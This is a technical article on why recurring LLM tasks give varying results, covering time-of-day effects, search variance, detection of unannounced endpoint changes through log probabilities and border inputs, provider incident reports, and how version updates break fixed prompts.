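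Running a task at the same hour every day would also disguise the 21-hour cycle. Eight cycles take exactly seven days, so a task that runs at 7:00 every morning would fall at one point in the cycle every Monday, another every Tuesday, and so on through the week. The owner would see a weekly pattern, if anything, and would probably look for its cause in the working week.

Tschisgale and Wulff advise researchers to spread their measurements evenly over one or more full weeks. This is sensible even if the rhythm isn't real, because it also evens out differences in the material, such as a shortage of news on Sundays.

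### Is server load the cause?

Tschisgale and Wulff suspect the rhythm comes from demand on the provider's servers. When a service is busy, its provider might shorten prompts or send some requests to a compressed version of the model, which would answer faster but less well. They did not record server load, and they acknowledge that their account is an interpretation, not a causal explanation.

Demand has a daily cycle. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of hosted open models, requests were lowest between 6:00 and 8:00 and highest between 15:00 and 16:00. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that traffic peaked in the afternoon and evening UTC, especially on weekdays.

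But a load cycle like this should produce a peak at 24 hours, and the GPT-4o scores have none. Scores that fell every weekday afternoon and fell less at weekends would still show a 24-hour cycle. That cycle would disappear only if the daily pattern cancelled out over the week, with scores on some days high at the hours when they were low on others. Neither traffic study describes demand that reverses in this way.

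More direct tests have found little effect of time on quality. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) checked whether the time of a query helped explain which answers were correct, after accounting for question difficulty. For every provider and model, the hour explained less than 0.11% of the variation and the day of the week less than 0.04%. If the six GPT-4o waves were real, they would explain about 2% of the variation in single answers. However, the test treated hours and weekdays separately, so it could miss a rhythm that differs from day to day.

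*Agents of Discovery* (2025) repeated one data-analysis task with GPT-4.1 over five days. Replies came faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the service, but average performance stayed about the same.

InfoQ (2025) reported Anthropic's statement that it never reduces the quality of its models because of demand, time of day or server load. The statement doesn't cover OpenAI's models, and Anthropic made it after three bugs had made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Quality on a hosted service can therefore change for weeks without following a daily cycle.

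Load influences answers by changing the batch size, which changes how numbers are rounded. But there's no obvious reason for rounding differences to favour wrong answers over right ones, and at temperature 1 the random draw has a far larger effect. Recording the response time of every query would have given Tschisgale and Wulff at least a rough measure of load. A better test, which they propose, is to repeat the experiment on a model that runs on a private machine, where a rhythm caused by other users should disappear.

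### When the task has to search first

The physics problem contained everything the model needed, but a model writing a news digest has to search for its material, which adds variation. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, notes that the search index and the pages retrieved can change between runs even at temperature zero.

*Don't Measure Once* measured this variation across days and within a single day. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Mode and Perplexity 32 common consumer questions from Switzerland, such as which laptops are currently the best. They did this daily for about 45 days between January and March 2026, with gaps. In late March they asked each service the same questions up to ten times and compared runs less than 24 hours apart. The table gives the average overlap between two answers, measured by the Jaccard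 index.

| Topic | Sources, consecutive days | Sources, within 24 hours | Brands, consecutive days | Brands, within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer electronics | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Real estate sales | 0.38 | 0.39 | – | – |
| Sporting goods | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Telecommunications | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

The overlap in cited sources was about the same in both cases, so most of the change that a daily reader would have noticed was already present between two runs on the same day. An index of 0.35 means that two lists of equal length share about half their items.

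The brand lists agreed less within a day than from one day to the next. This is odd, because time should only add differences. The two sets of answers came from different weeks, so subtracting one column from the other doesn't give the effect of time.

Comparing each day only with the next also can't rule out a slow drift, because each list could be close to the previous day's while the lists moved steadily away from January's. Another study, which the survey summarises, compared answers two months apart and found that the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews overlapped by 18%, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. Those figures combine real changes on the web with chance differences between runs, so they don't establish a drift in the model either.

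Studies rank the services differently. In *Don't Measure Once*, Gemini had the highest overlap of cited sources within a day, at 0.51, and Perplexity had 0.28. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), which used different questions, found about 0.30 for Gemini and 0.50 for Perplexity. Published figures for a service are therefore a poor guide to what is normal for a particular digest.

ChatGPT had the lowest source overlap, at 0.23, even excluding the 57.8% of its runs that cited no source. It often answered without searching the web, particularly when a question asked for a definition. For a news digest, a run that doesn't search is much worse than one that finds different pages, and counting the cited sources on each run would detect the problem.

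Lists drawn from a larger pool also tend to repeat less. In the ten cybersecurity reports of *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, the typical report named 162 different things. At the median overlap of 0.12, two such reports would have about 35 in common. Countries and known groups of attackers recurred most often, while products and techniques hardly recurred at all. For most categories, the tenth report still added new names at about the same rate as the earlier ones. A brief that asks for news about 12 named companies should therefore give more repeatable coverage than one that asks for important news about an industry.

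*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), a study of AI search on Reddit, found that identical queries often retrieved substantially different sources, even though the answers were similar in language. Two digests can likewise have the same tone and layout but draw on different material, so a reader may not notice how much the coverage varies.

Repeating the search shows more reliably what a task normally covers. *Don't Measure Once* recommends running each question at least seven times, which brings the standard error of a brand's estimated rate of appearance below 0.10. That figure may be too optimistic, because the calculation resamples only ten runs and averages over many brands. For an item that appears half the time, seven independent runs give a standard error of 0.19, and it takes 25 to reach 0.10.

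Repetition can also improve the digest. If a story has a 60% chance of appearing in any one run, and the runs are independent, merging the lists from three runs raises the chance to 94%. The extra searches cost more and produce duplicates that have to be removed. Repeating the search also won't find a story that the search engine never returns.

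## Hourly checks for unannounced changes at 189 model endpoints

Tschisgale and Wulff used 6,930 answers to follow one snapshot at one provider. Someone who runs a daily digest mostly wants to know whether the provider has changed the model since last week, and looking for such a change can be far cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and looked for sudden shifts in the replies. An endpoint is an address where a provider serves a particular model, so the same model at two providers has two endpoints.

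### How one token can reveal a change

Some providers return the log probabilities of the most likely candidates for each token, along with the token the model wrote. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so 20% becomes about −1.6 and 15% about −1.9. Using the text alone, one would need about 900 replies from before a change and 900 from after it to detect that a word's probability had fallen from 20% to 15%, but with log probabilities a handful may be enough.

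A single pair of replies won't do, because log probabilities fluctuate between identical requests, for the same rounding reasons that make text vary at temperature zero. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compare averages:

1. Send "x", ask for one token, and record the log probabilities that come back. Providers return between five and 20 of them.
2. Repeat this several times in each of two periods.
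3. For every token that appears in any of the lists, average its log probability within each period. If a token is missing from a list, use the lowest value in that list.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all n tokens:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

Suppose that only three tokens ever appear:

| Token | Average, first period | Average, second period | Difference |
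|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | −0.50 | −0.52 | 0.02 |
| It | −1.60 | −1.90 | 0.30 |
| X | −2.90 | −2.62 | 0.28 |

Here S is 0.60/3, or 0.20. A permutation test shows whether chance could easily produce a value that high. It pools the replies from both periods, splits them at random into two groups, recomputes S, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the observed value.

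With three replies from each period, there are only 20 possible splits. If the replies within each period are nearly identical, the real split and its mirror image both give 0.20, and every other split mixes the periods and gives about 0.07. The p-value is then 2/20, or 0.1, which is weak evidence even though the two periods look quite different. With ten replies from each period, there are 184,756 splits, and the same pattern gives a p-value of about 0.00001.

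### Accuracy and cost

To test log probability tracking on known changes, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models. They made each version by fine-tuning a model (training it further) on 1 to 512 conversations, deleting some of its weights, or adding random noise to the weights. They then compared the method with two others. The first compares a model's scores on 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The second, Model Equality Testing, compares 50-token replies to 25 prompts.

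The accuracy figure below is the chance that a method gives a higher score when it compares the original model with an altered one than when it compares the original with itself. Guessing would give 0.5. The cost is for a year of hourly sampling at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Accuracy | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
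| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap considerably, so tracking's main advantage over the algebra questions is its lower cost. For very small changes, however, tracking is clearly more sensitive. It could reliably detect the removal of one weight in a thousand, whereas the algebra questions needed the removal of one in 16, and Model Equality Testing needed half. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

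Longer prompts hardly improved accuracy. A 33-token prompt was only about one percentage point more accurate than the letter "x", because most changes to a model slightly affect all its replies.

DailyBench, an earlier attempt at continuous monitoring, ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Few people would pay that to protect one news digest, but it isn't much for a company whose business depends on a model. A benchmark can also show whether the model has become better or worse at something, which log probabilities can't.

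### Thirty-seven suspected changes

In the field study, Chauvin and colleagues had no list of real changes to check their alarms against, so they set a very strict threshold. Every hour they compared the latest 24 samples from each endpoint with the 24 before them. They counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

At an ordinary 5% significance level, the test would have raised nearly 19,000 false alarms, because the endpoints were observed for about 375,000 hours in total. Because the threshold was strict, the field study could detect only large changes. An S of 1.0 means that the probabilities of the tracked tokens rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The change in the three-token example, with an S of 0.20, would have been far too small to raise an alarm. The lab result that the method can detect a single step of fine-tuning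 therefore doesn't apply to the alarms in the field.

Even so, the study found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, at seven of the ten providers:

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoint-years observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 0.8 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 0.9 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
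| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| All | 37 | 189 | 0.86 | 42.8 |

In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about the changes the study had found by then. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, but Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. This makes the changes flagged at Nebius more plausible, though no provider confirmed a particular one.

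Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The published weights stay the same, but a provider chooses the hardware, software and numerical precision, and can change any of them. The number is high partly because most of the 189 endpoints served open models. Judging by the table, the other three changes were at Azure and xAI. Azure, xAI and OpenAI together had about 0.27 changes per endpoint-year, compared with about 1.1 at the other seven providers. This difference is large even after accounting for the number of endpoints and how long each was tracked, but the lower rate is based on only three changes.

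A suspected change may also be harmless. On one model at Chutes, the names of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which probably reflects a superficial change in how the software turns tokens into text. On a DeepSeek model at Crusoe, a different token became the most likely one after the change. Log probability tracking can't show whether either change would have affected a digest.

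A provider's change interfered with the monitoring, which was itself a recurring task. On September 24, 2025, between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Requests for a single token then failed with an error, although OpenAI's own API still accepted them.

### The chance of a change in twelve weeks

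If changes arrive at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of at least one in a time t is 1 − exp(−λt). At 0.86 changes a year, the chance over twelve weeks (0.23 years) is about 18%. As a rough check, 29 of the study's 189 endpoints (15%) had at least one suspected change over an average observation period of just under twelve weeks.

The average is a poor guide for any particular task because the rate of change varies by provider. At the rate observed at Fireworks, a task would have about a 40% chance of encountering an unannounced change over twelve weeks. OpenAI's endpoints showed no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, which is consistent with any rate up to about 0.43 a year, or a chance of 10% or less over twelve weeks. That limit is optimistic because it treats the 19 endpoints as independent. If they share hardware and software, one upgrade could affect many of them at once, and a few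 months without changes would be weaker evidence about the next few.

Changes also clustered on particular endpoints. Two endpoints, one serving Hermes 4 at Nebius and the other a DeepSeek model at Fireworks, had three suspected changes each. The total of 37 counts two changes twice, because they appeared on both the free and paid endpoints for the same models. However, the strict threshold must have excluded many smaller changes. The 18% is therefore best read as the chance of a large, abrupt shift at a typical endpoint in this sample, where most endpoints served open models.

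Changes are still rare enough that a match in dates is informative. At 0.86 changes a year, the chance of one on any given day is about one in 400. If a digest loses a section on the same day the tracker raises an alarm, coincidence is an unlikely explanation, unless the owner has searched through many odd digests and alarms to find a match.

### Two findings about the same GPT-4o snapshot

One of the OpenAI endpoints served gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the snapshot that Tschisgale and Wulff tested on a physics problem. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in it between June and December 2025. Those months include the whole period in which the physics scores appeared to rise and fall in daily and weekly cycles.

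The two findings don't conflict, because the tracker's alarm barely responds to such cycles. Each of its averages covers 24 hours, so a 24-hour cycle cancels out and only about 12% of a 21-hour cycle remains. A weekly cycle would remain after averaging, but it would raise an alarm only if it moved S above 1.0 from one day to the next. The absence of an alarm therefore doesn't show that the cycles were due to chance. The physics data give better reasons to doubt them.

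The hourly log probabilities behind the alarm could provide a much better test. One explanation that Tschisgale and Wulff suggest is that OpenAI switched some requests to a compressed model every busy afternoon. If so, the log probabilities should have shifted each time. The random choice of tokens, which accounts for most of the variation in the physics scores, doesn't affect log probabilities. A Fourier analysis of the hourly values from August to October could therefore reveal a much smaller rhythm than ten physics answers can.

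The physics study is better at detecting a slow decline because it looked for a trend across the whole three months, while the tracker's alarm compares each day only with the day before. If a provider moved its traffic to a new system a little at a time, shifting the average log probabilities by 3 over 60 days, each daily step would be only 0.05, too small to trigger the alarm. Also comparing each new day with a fixed first week would catch the shift without extra requests.

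Log probability tracking can detect changes that don't affect a physics score. If an update made a model more likely to open its replies with a greeting, its score on the four statements about batteries would stay the same, but a strict parser might start to reject its digests. But the tracker checks only the first token of a reply to "x", which might not change if a provider shortened answers by adjusting how readily the model stops writing. Chauvin and colleagues consider such cases rare, since most realistic changes alter the model's weights.

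Neither result necessarily holds for the same model at another company. During the same months, the tracker found one suspected change in an endpoint named gpt-4o on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It is unclear from the name whether the endpoint served the same snapshot.

### Detecting changes from text alone

Only 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities. For the rest, a test has to use the text they return. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with very few requests, using the near-ties that make output vary at temperature zero.

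A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the reply. At temperature zero, most prompts always give the same first token, even after a small change to the model. With a border input, rounding decides between the tied tokens, so repeated requests give a mixture of them. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and then only one of them appears.

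To find border inputs, the method sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those whose replies differ. It then samples each of these prompts 50 times as a reference. A later check needs only three replies to each of five prompts. If each prompt has two equally likely replies and nothing has changed, all three replies to a given prompt will match a quarter of the time. This will happen for all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks, so it is strong evidence of a change.

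On altered open models, the method reached an accuracy of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The next-best method that needs only text reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, though some models had to reason before answering, which made each request more expensive.

In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight, or 15%. The log probability study found about the same share over twelve weeks. The higher rate in this trial, which is based on only eight cases, could come from the choice of endpoints, which were mostly cheap, or from the more sensitive test.

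One of the eight has an independent explanation. According to its public changelog, the provider Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion on January 29, 2026. A digest that used the old name would have kept running without an error, but the new model would have written it. Two more of the eight may have been similar replacements of a DeepSeek model at other providers.

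Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a heavier method, Stability Monitor. It sends 800 short requests every few hours and converts each reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares the new replies X with baseline replies Y by their energy distance:

E = 2·avg‖X − Y‖ − avg‖X − X′‖ − avg‖Y − Y′‖

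The first term measures how far apart the two sets of replies are, and the other two subtract the spread within each set. If both sets have the same distribution, the expected result is zero. If every old reply were at 0 on a line and every new one at 1, the result would be 2. The monitor calculates this for each prompt, adds up the results and runs a permutation test. It also accumulates evidence over successive comparisons with the same baseline, so a small lasting difference can eventually raise an alarm.

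Leshin and colleagues tested this by changing a model on their own server while the monitor ran every hour. The next check detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software, and a switch to quantized weights, which store numbers less precisely to save memory. The monitor needed 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. A monitor that needs so many requests to detect a small change in settings can't help much with a task that runs once a day, unless it is a shared service that publishes its results.

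In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' public monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The model's weights had presumably stayed the same, so the case shows that changing hardware can alter output enough for a monitor to detect. The log probability study had no such confirmation from a provider.

A month earlier, the monitor had followed one version of the Kimi K2 model at several providers. It detected no changes at Moonshot, the company that created the model, but raised an alarm on nearly every check at DeepInfra. DeepInfra was probably sending requests to machines with different hardware or software, which made the output vary all the time, rather than replacing the model every few hours. The owner of a recurring task there would have seen wide variation between runs, which a list of "change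 events" would have misdescribed.

Finished texts can also serve as evidence. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had language models write thousands of invented reviews, news stories and tweets. They measured features such as vocabulary and emotional tone, then compared the results using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of January's digests and 70% of February's were under 400 words, the gap would be at least 0.4. With 30 digests in each month, a gap that large would be statistically significant.

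This requires no extra work for someone who keeps old digests, but the news also changes from month to month, so a quiet February could produce shorter digests even with the same model. Running the task regularly on one saved set of articles would remove that problem. Testing several features also calls for stronger evidence for each, as Dima and colleagues require, because one of them may differ by chance. They compared very different models, from small GPT-3 versions to GPT-3.5, so their success doesn't show that the method would detect a minor update.

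Other tests compare an endpoint with a trusted copy of the model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models and could secretly substitute cheaper ones. In its test, a model picks from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, 50 times for each of five questions. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern identifies them well. A full test costs between $0.003 and $0.048.

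The reference pattern could also come from the same endpoint a month earlier, so that the test checks for changes over time. Both runs would need the same settings, because Miao and colleagues found that changing the configuration, such as the system prompt, could make the test reject the correct model.

### Faults that providers found and explained

Outside monitoring can show when an endpoint changed, but not why. Providers can explain the cause, and a few have published accounts of quality problems that users noticed first. Chauvin and colleagues cite the bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025 as an example of routing errors that sent requests to misconfigured servers. They report that the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

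A fault of this kind is easy to mistake for random variation. If 16% of requests go wrong independently, a digest that makes one request a day has a 70% chance of at least one bad day in a week, but will probably work when its owner reruns it to investigate. Averages also hide such a fault. Anthropic's models weren't among the 189 endpoints, but if a fault had affected 16% of requests at one of those endpoints, S would have risen above 1.0 only if the log probabilities on the affected requests had shifted by more than 6.

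Anthropic published another account on April 23, 2026. This time, three separate changes had affected Claude Code and two related products, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains:

| Dates | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Faster but somewhat weaker answers |
| March 26 to April 10 | Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
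| April 16 to April 20 | New instruction to write less | A 3% drop on one coding evaluation |

An hourly check of the model itself would have found nothing, because the changes were in the product that wraps the model and did not affect Anthropic's API. A digest that ran in Claude Code might have become worse, better and worse again within seven weeks, while one that called the model directly would have carried on as before. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation" because each change affected different users at different times.

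The second change could have been especially bad for recurring tasks. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour or more, to make resuming it cheaper. The bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. A task that runs every two hours in one continuing session leaves it idle for an hour or more before every run, while someone who types all afternoon may never do so.

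The instruction to write less may also have affected digests. It limited final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail, which would leave a digest with eight sections about 12 words for each. The model may well have treated digests as an exception, and Anthropic measured the effect only on coding. But if a digest suddenly became much shorter on April 17, its owner would have had no reason to suspect an instruction that they had not written and could not see.

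Anthropic's tests missed these problems partly because many of its staff used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. Two unrelated experiments hid the deletion bug in most of the sessions where employees might have noticed it. The bug also got past code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to trace it after starting to look. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of testing, and only a broader set of evaluations later revealed the 3% drop.

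A drop this small is hard to detect, even for a company with its own evaluations. If the drop is from 80% to 77% of tasks completed, a simple comparison would need about 2,900 tasks with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. One person's nightly code review would take years to produce that many results.

Providers also announce some faults before they know the cause, which at least gives a task's owner a date to compare with a bad run. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a status notice from October 27, listed three affected parts of the company's API and said only that OpenAI was investigating. In such notices, "degraded performance" may mean slow or failed requests rather than worse answers.

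In autumn 2025, users complained that OpenAI's Codex was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the company's engineers investigated for a week and found several small problems, but no single large one behind a steady decline. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI stopped using it. A bug in the software that restricts which tokens the model may choose made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

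The engineers also found that OpenAI's software had begun adding two extra line breaks around the description of the available tools. They concluded that this did not affect performance. Log probabilities are so sensitive to the exact input that a tracker whose requests included tools might still have detected the change. An alarm is therefore a reason to test a task's output, but it doesn't prove that the output has become worse.

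Changes in how people used Codex were part of the explanation. More sessions had grown long enough to need compaction, in which the model replaces a long history with a summary, and results got worse with each compaction. Users had also connected more tools over time. Tibo recommends short conversations and simple setups, which suggests that some users may have seen worse results because their sessions and setups had changed.

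## What happens to a fixed prompt when the model version changes

A new model version is a different model running a prompt that someone wrote and tested on the old one. Changing versions can affect a recurring task much more than an unannounced change at an endpoint. It can also make some things better and others worse, as happened with GPT-4 in 2023.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, sent the same prompts to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. These are some of the GPT-4 results in the final version of their paper:

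| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that passed its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| Yes or no, in exactly the requested format | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Research questions answered through the LangChain framework | 1.2% | 37.8% |

According to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the paper that reported GPT-4's fall in accuracy on prime numbers showed a change in the model's behaviour but no loss of ability. Many people had taken the fall as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. But an early version of the paper had tested only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The critique tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March snapshot almost always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot almost always guessed "composite".

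The final version, which uses 500 primes and 500 composites, supports most of this criticism. The June snapshot labeled about 99% of the numbers composite, which gives a score of about 50% on this set. It did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and the average answer length fell from 638 characters to four.

However, the critics went too far in calling both snapshots equally bad. The composites they tested had no factor below 30, whereas about four in five composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. On the paper's easier mix, the March snapshot scored 84.0% when asked to work in steps and 59.6% when not, so asking for steps helped.

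The code result is more relevant to recurring tasks. The prompts asked for only the code to solve 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site that tests submitted programs. The June snapshot put three backticks and the word "python" before its code and three more backticks after it. These marks format the text as code in a chat window, but Python can't run them. Five of the 50 June answers passed as delivered, compared with 26 in March. With the marks removed, 35 of the June answers passed. The model had become better at programming, but a script that ran its output directly would have failed more often than in March.

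An even smaller change caused the collapse in the yes-or-no test. The June snapshot still put its answer in square brackets, as the prompt asked, but it capitalised the first letter. A parser that ignores capitals would be unaffected, but a case-sensitive one would reject nearly every answer.

By contrast, the March snapshot rarely followed the answer format required by LangChain, a framework for building software on language models, so LangChain sometimes discarded correct answers because it could not parse them. An update that broke one program could therefore fix another.

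Random variation doesn't explain differences this large. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the March and June versions, whereas running the same version twice changed 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models had become better or worse.

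### Requirements that nobody wrote down

The prompts in the code test explicitly asked for only code, but task owners often rely on something their prompts never mention. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how well models still meet such unwritten requirements after an update.

They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task, and they rotated the ten so that every requirement was stated in some prompts and left out of others. A script or a language model then checked each output against all 20. The model's verdicts agreed with human ones 95.6% of the time.

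Yang and colleagues studied model updates using three dated snapshots of GPT-4o and three versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Most combinations of prompt, requirement and update stayed stable or improved, but 22.9% got worse. When the prompt didn't state a requirement, the share of outputs that met it fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice as often as when the prompt did state it.

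One of the sharpest drops came from a small update, from the May to the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. Output became 48% less likely to be "skimmable" when the prompt didn't ask for that. It also became 14% less likely to mention customer support.

These drops happen because a model fills the gaps in a prompt with its own defaults, and a new version has different defaults. Suppose the brief for the eight-section digest lists the sections but doesn't specify a layout. The old version gives each section a heading and short bullet points. The owner likes this layout but never thinks to add it to the brief. The new version covers the same eight subjects in long paragraphs. Both versions follow the brief equally well, but the new digest is harder for the reader to navigate, and a parser that splits the text at headings finds no sections.

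An owner can't tell from months of good digests whether the layout comes from the prompt or from the model's default, because the output looks the same either way. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unwritten requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements, so format is where an owner is most likely to rely on a default without knowing it. It was only 22.9% for requirements that apply in certain situations, such as warning travellers about the weather. Trying the prompt on a second model is an easy way to find some of the requirements missing from it, since a feature that disappears was probably a default.

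Models follow long lists of instructions less well, so writing every requirement into the prompt is only a partial solution. When given one requirement at a time, models complied 98.7% of the time on average. When given 19 at once, GPT-4o complied 85.0% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79.7% of the time.

Yang and colleagues built a program that searches for the best subset of requirements to state in a prompt. It improved compliance by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%, partly by dropping requirements that the model already met by default. The drawback for a recurring task is that the trimmed prompt depends more heavily on one version's defaults. The researchers recommend checking all the requirements after each update, including those left out of the prompt, and choosing again which to state.

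A language model generated most of the requirements, people selected the important ones, and the prompts were artificial, so the exact rates may differ for real tasks.

### A better average with new mistakes

A new version can also get individual items wrong that the old one got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call this a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong:

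NFR = P(new version wrong | old version right)

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, October 2026) shows how common such flips are in a task much like choosing stories for a digest. Models read a search query and a passage, then graded the passage's relevance from 0 to 3. The study compared their grades with human ones from two public test collections. The prompts stayed the same and the temperature stayed at zero across 23 model versions in six product lines from Google, OpenAI, Qwen and Llama.

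Newer versions weren't consistently better. The table shows results for six model updates, using a prompt that asks for the grade directly. Each score is the share of the model's grades that exactly matched the human grades, averaged over the two collections.

| Update | Old score | New score | Right to wrong, share of all pairs | Share of old right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 | 48% | 49% | 2.3% | 5% |
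| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 | 43% | 50% | 4.8% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 | 53% | 58% | 5.7% | 11% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 23% | 38% | 6.7% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 59% | 46% | 22.6% | 38% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 58% | 37% | 28.0% | 48% |

The last column, the negative flip rate, follows from the others. The published rates fit the scores only as shares of all query-passage pairs, although Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% for GPT-5 mini as a share of its predecessor's correct judgements. The predecessor scored 58%, so losing 28% of its correct judgements would lower the score by at most 16 points, but the score fell by 21. GPT-5 mini therefore misjudged nearly half of the pairs its predecessor had judged correctly.

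The Llama update shows how many errors a rising average can hide. Per 1,000 pairs, the published rates work out roughly as follows:

| | Llama 3.1 right | Llama 3.1 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 right** | 167 | 67 | 234 |
| **Llama 3 wrong** | 218 | 548 | 766 |
| **Total** | 385 | 615 | 1,000 |

The new version got 218 judgements right that Llama 3 had got wrong, and 67 wrong that Llama 3 had got right, so its score rose by about 15 points. A user who relied on Llama 3's 234 correct judgements would still have found 67 of them wrong after the update.

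Going back to the old version would have lost far more pairs, with 218, or 21.8%, flipping from right to wrong. For this reason, Yu and colleagues warn against switching to older models to save money. The losses from going back exceed the losses from going forward by exactly the gain in the score, so when an update lowers the score, going back loses fewer pairs than going forward. Returning from GPT-5 mini to GPT-4o mini, for example, would have lost only about 7% of pairs and regained 28%.

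The effect of an update also depended on the prompt. In Yu and colleagues' second prompt, the model rated how well the passage answered a fixed set of questions, and these ratings determined the grade. With this rubric, the loss from updating Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 was 11.5% of pairs, up from 4.8% with the first prompt. The loss from updating GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini was also 11.5%, down from 28.0%, and the average score improved slightly.

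Qwen's scores on the 2019 collection varied most. With the rubric, they were 48% for Qwen2.5, 15% for Qwen3 and 56% for Qwen3.5. With the direct prompt, they fell from 58% to 43% and then 36%. Qwen3.5 was therefore the best of the three versions with the rubric and the worst with the direct prompt. Someone choosing a model for a news watch can't rely on a result obtained with a different prompt.

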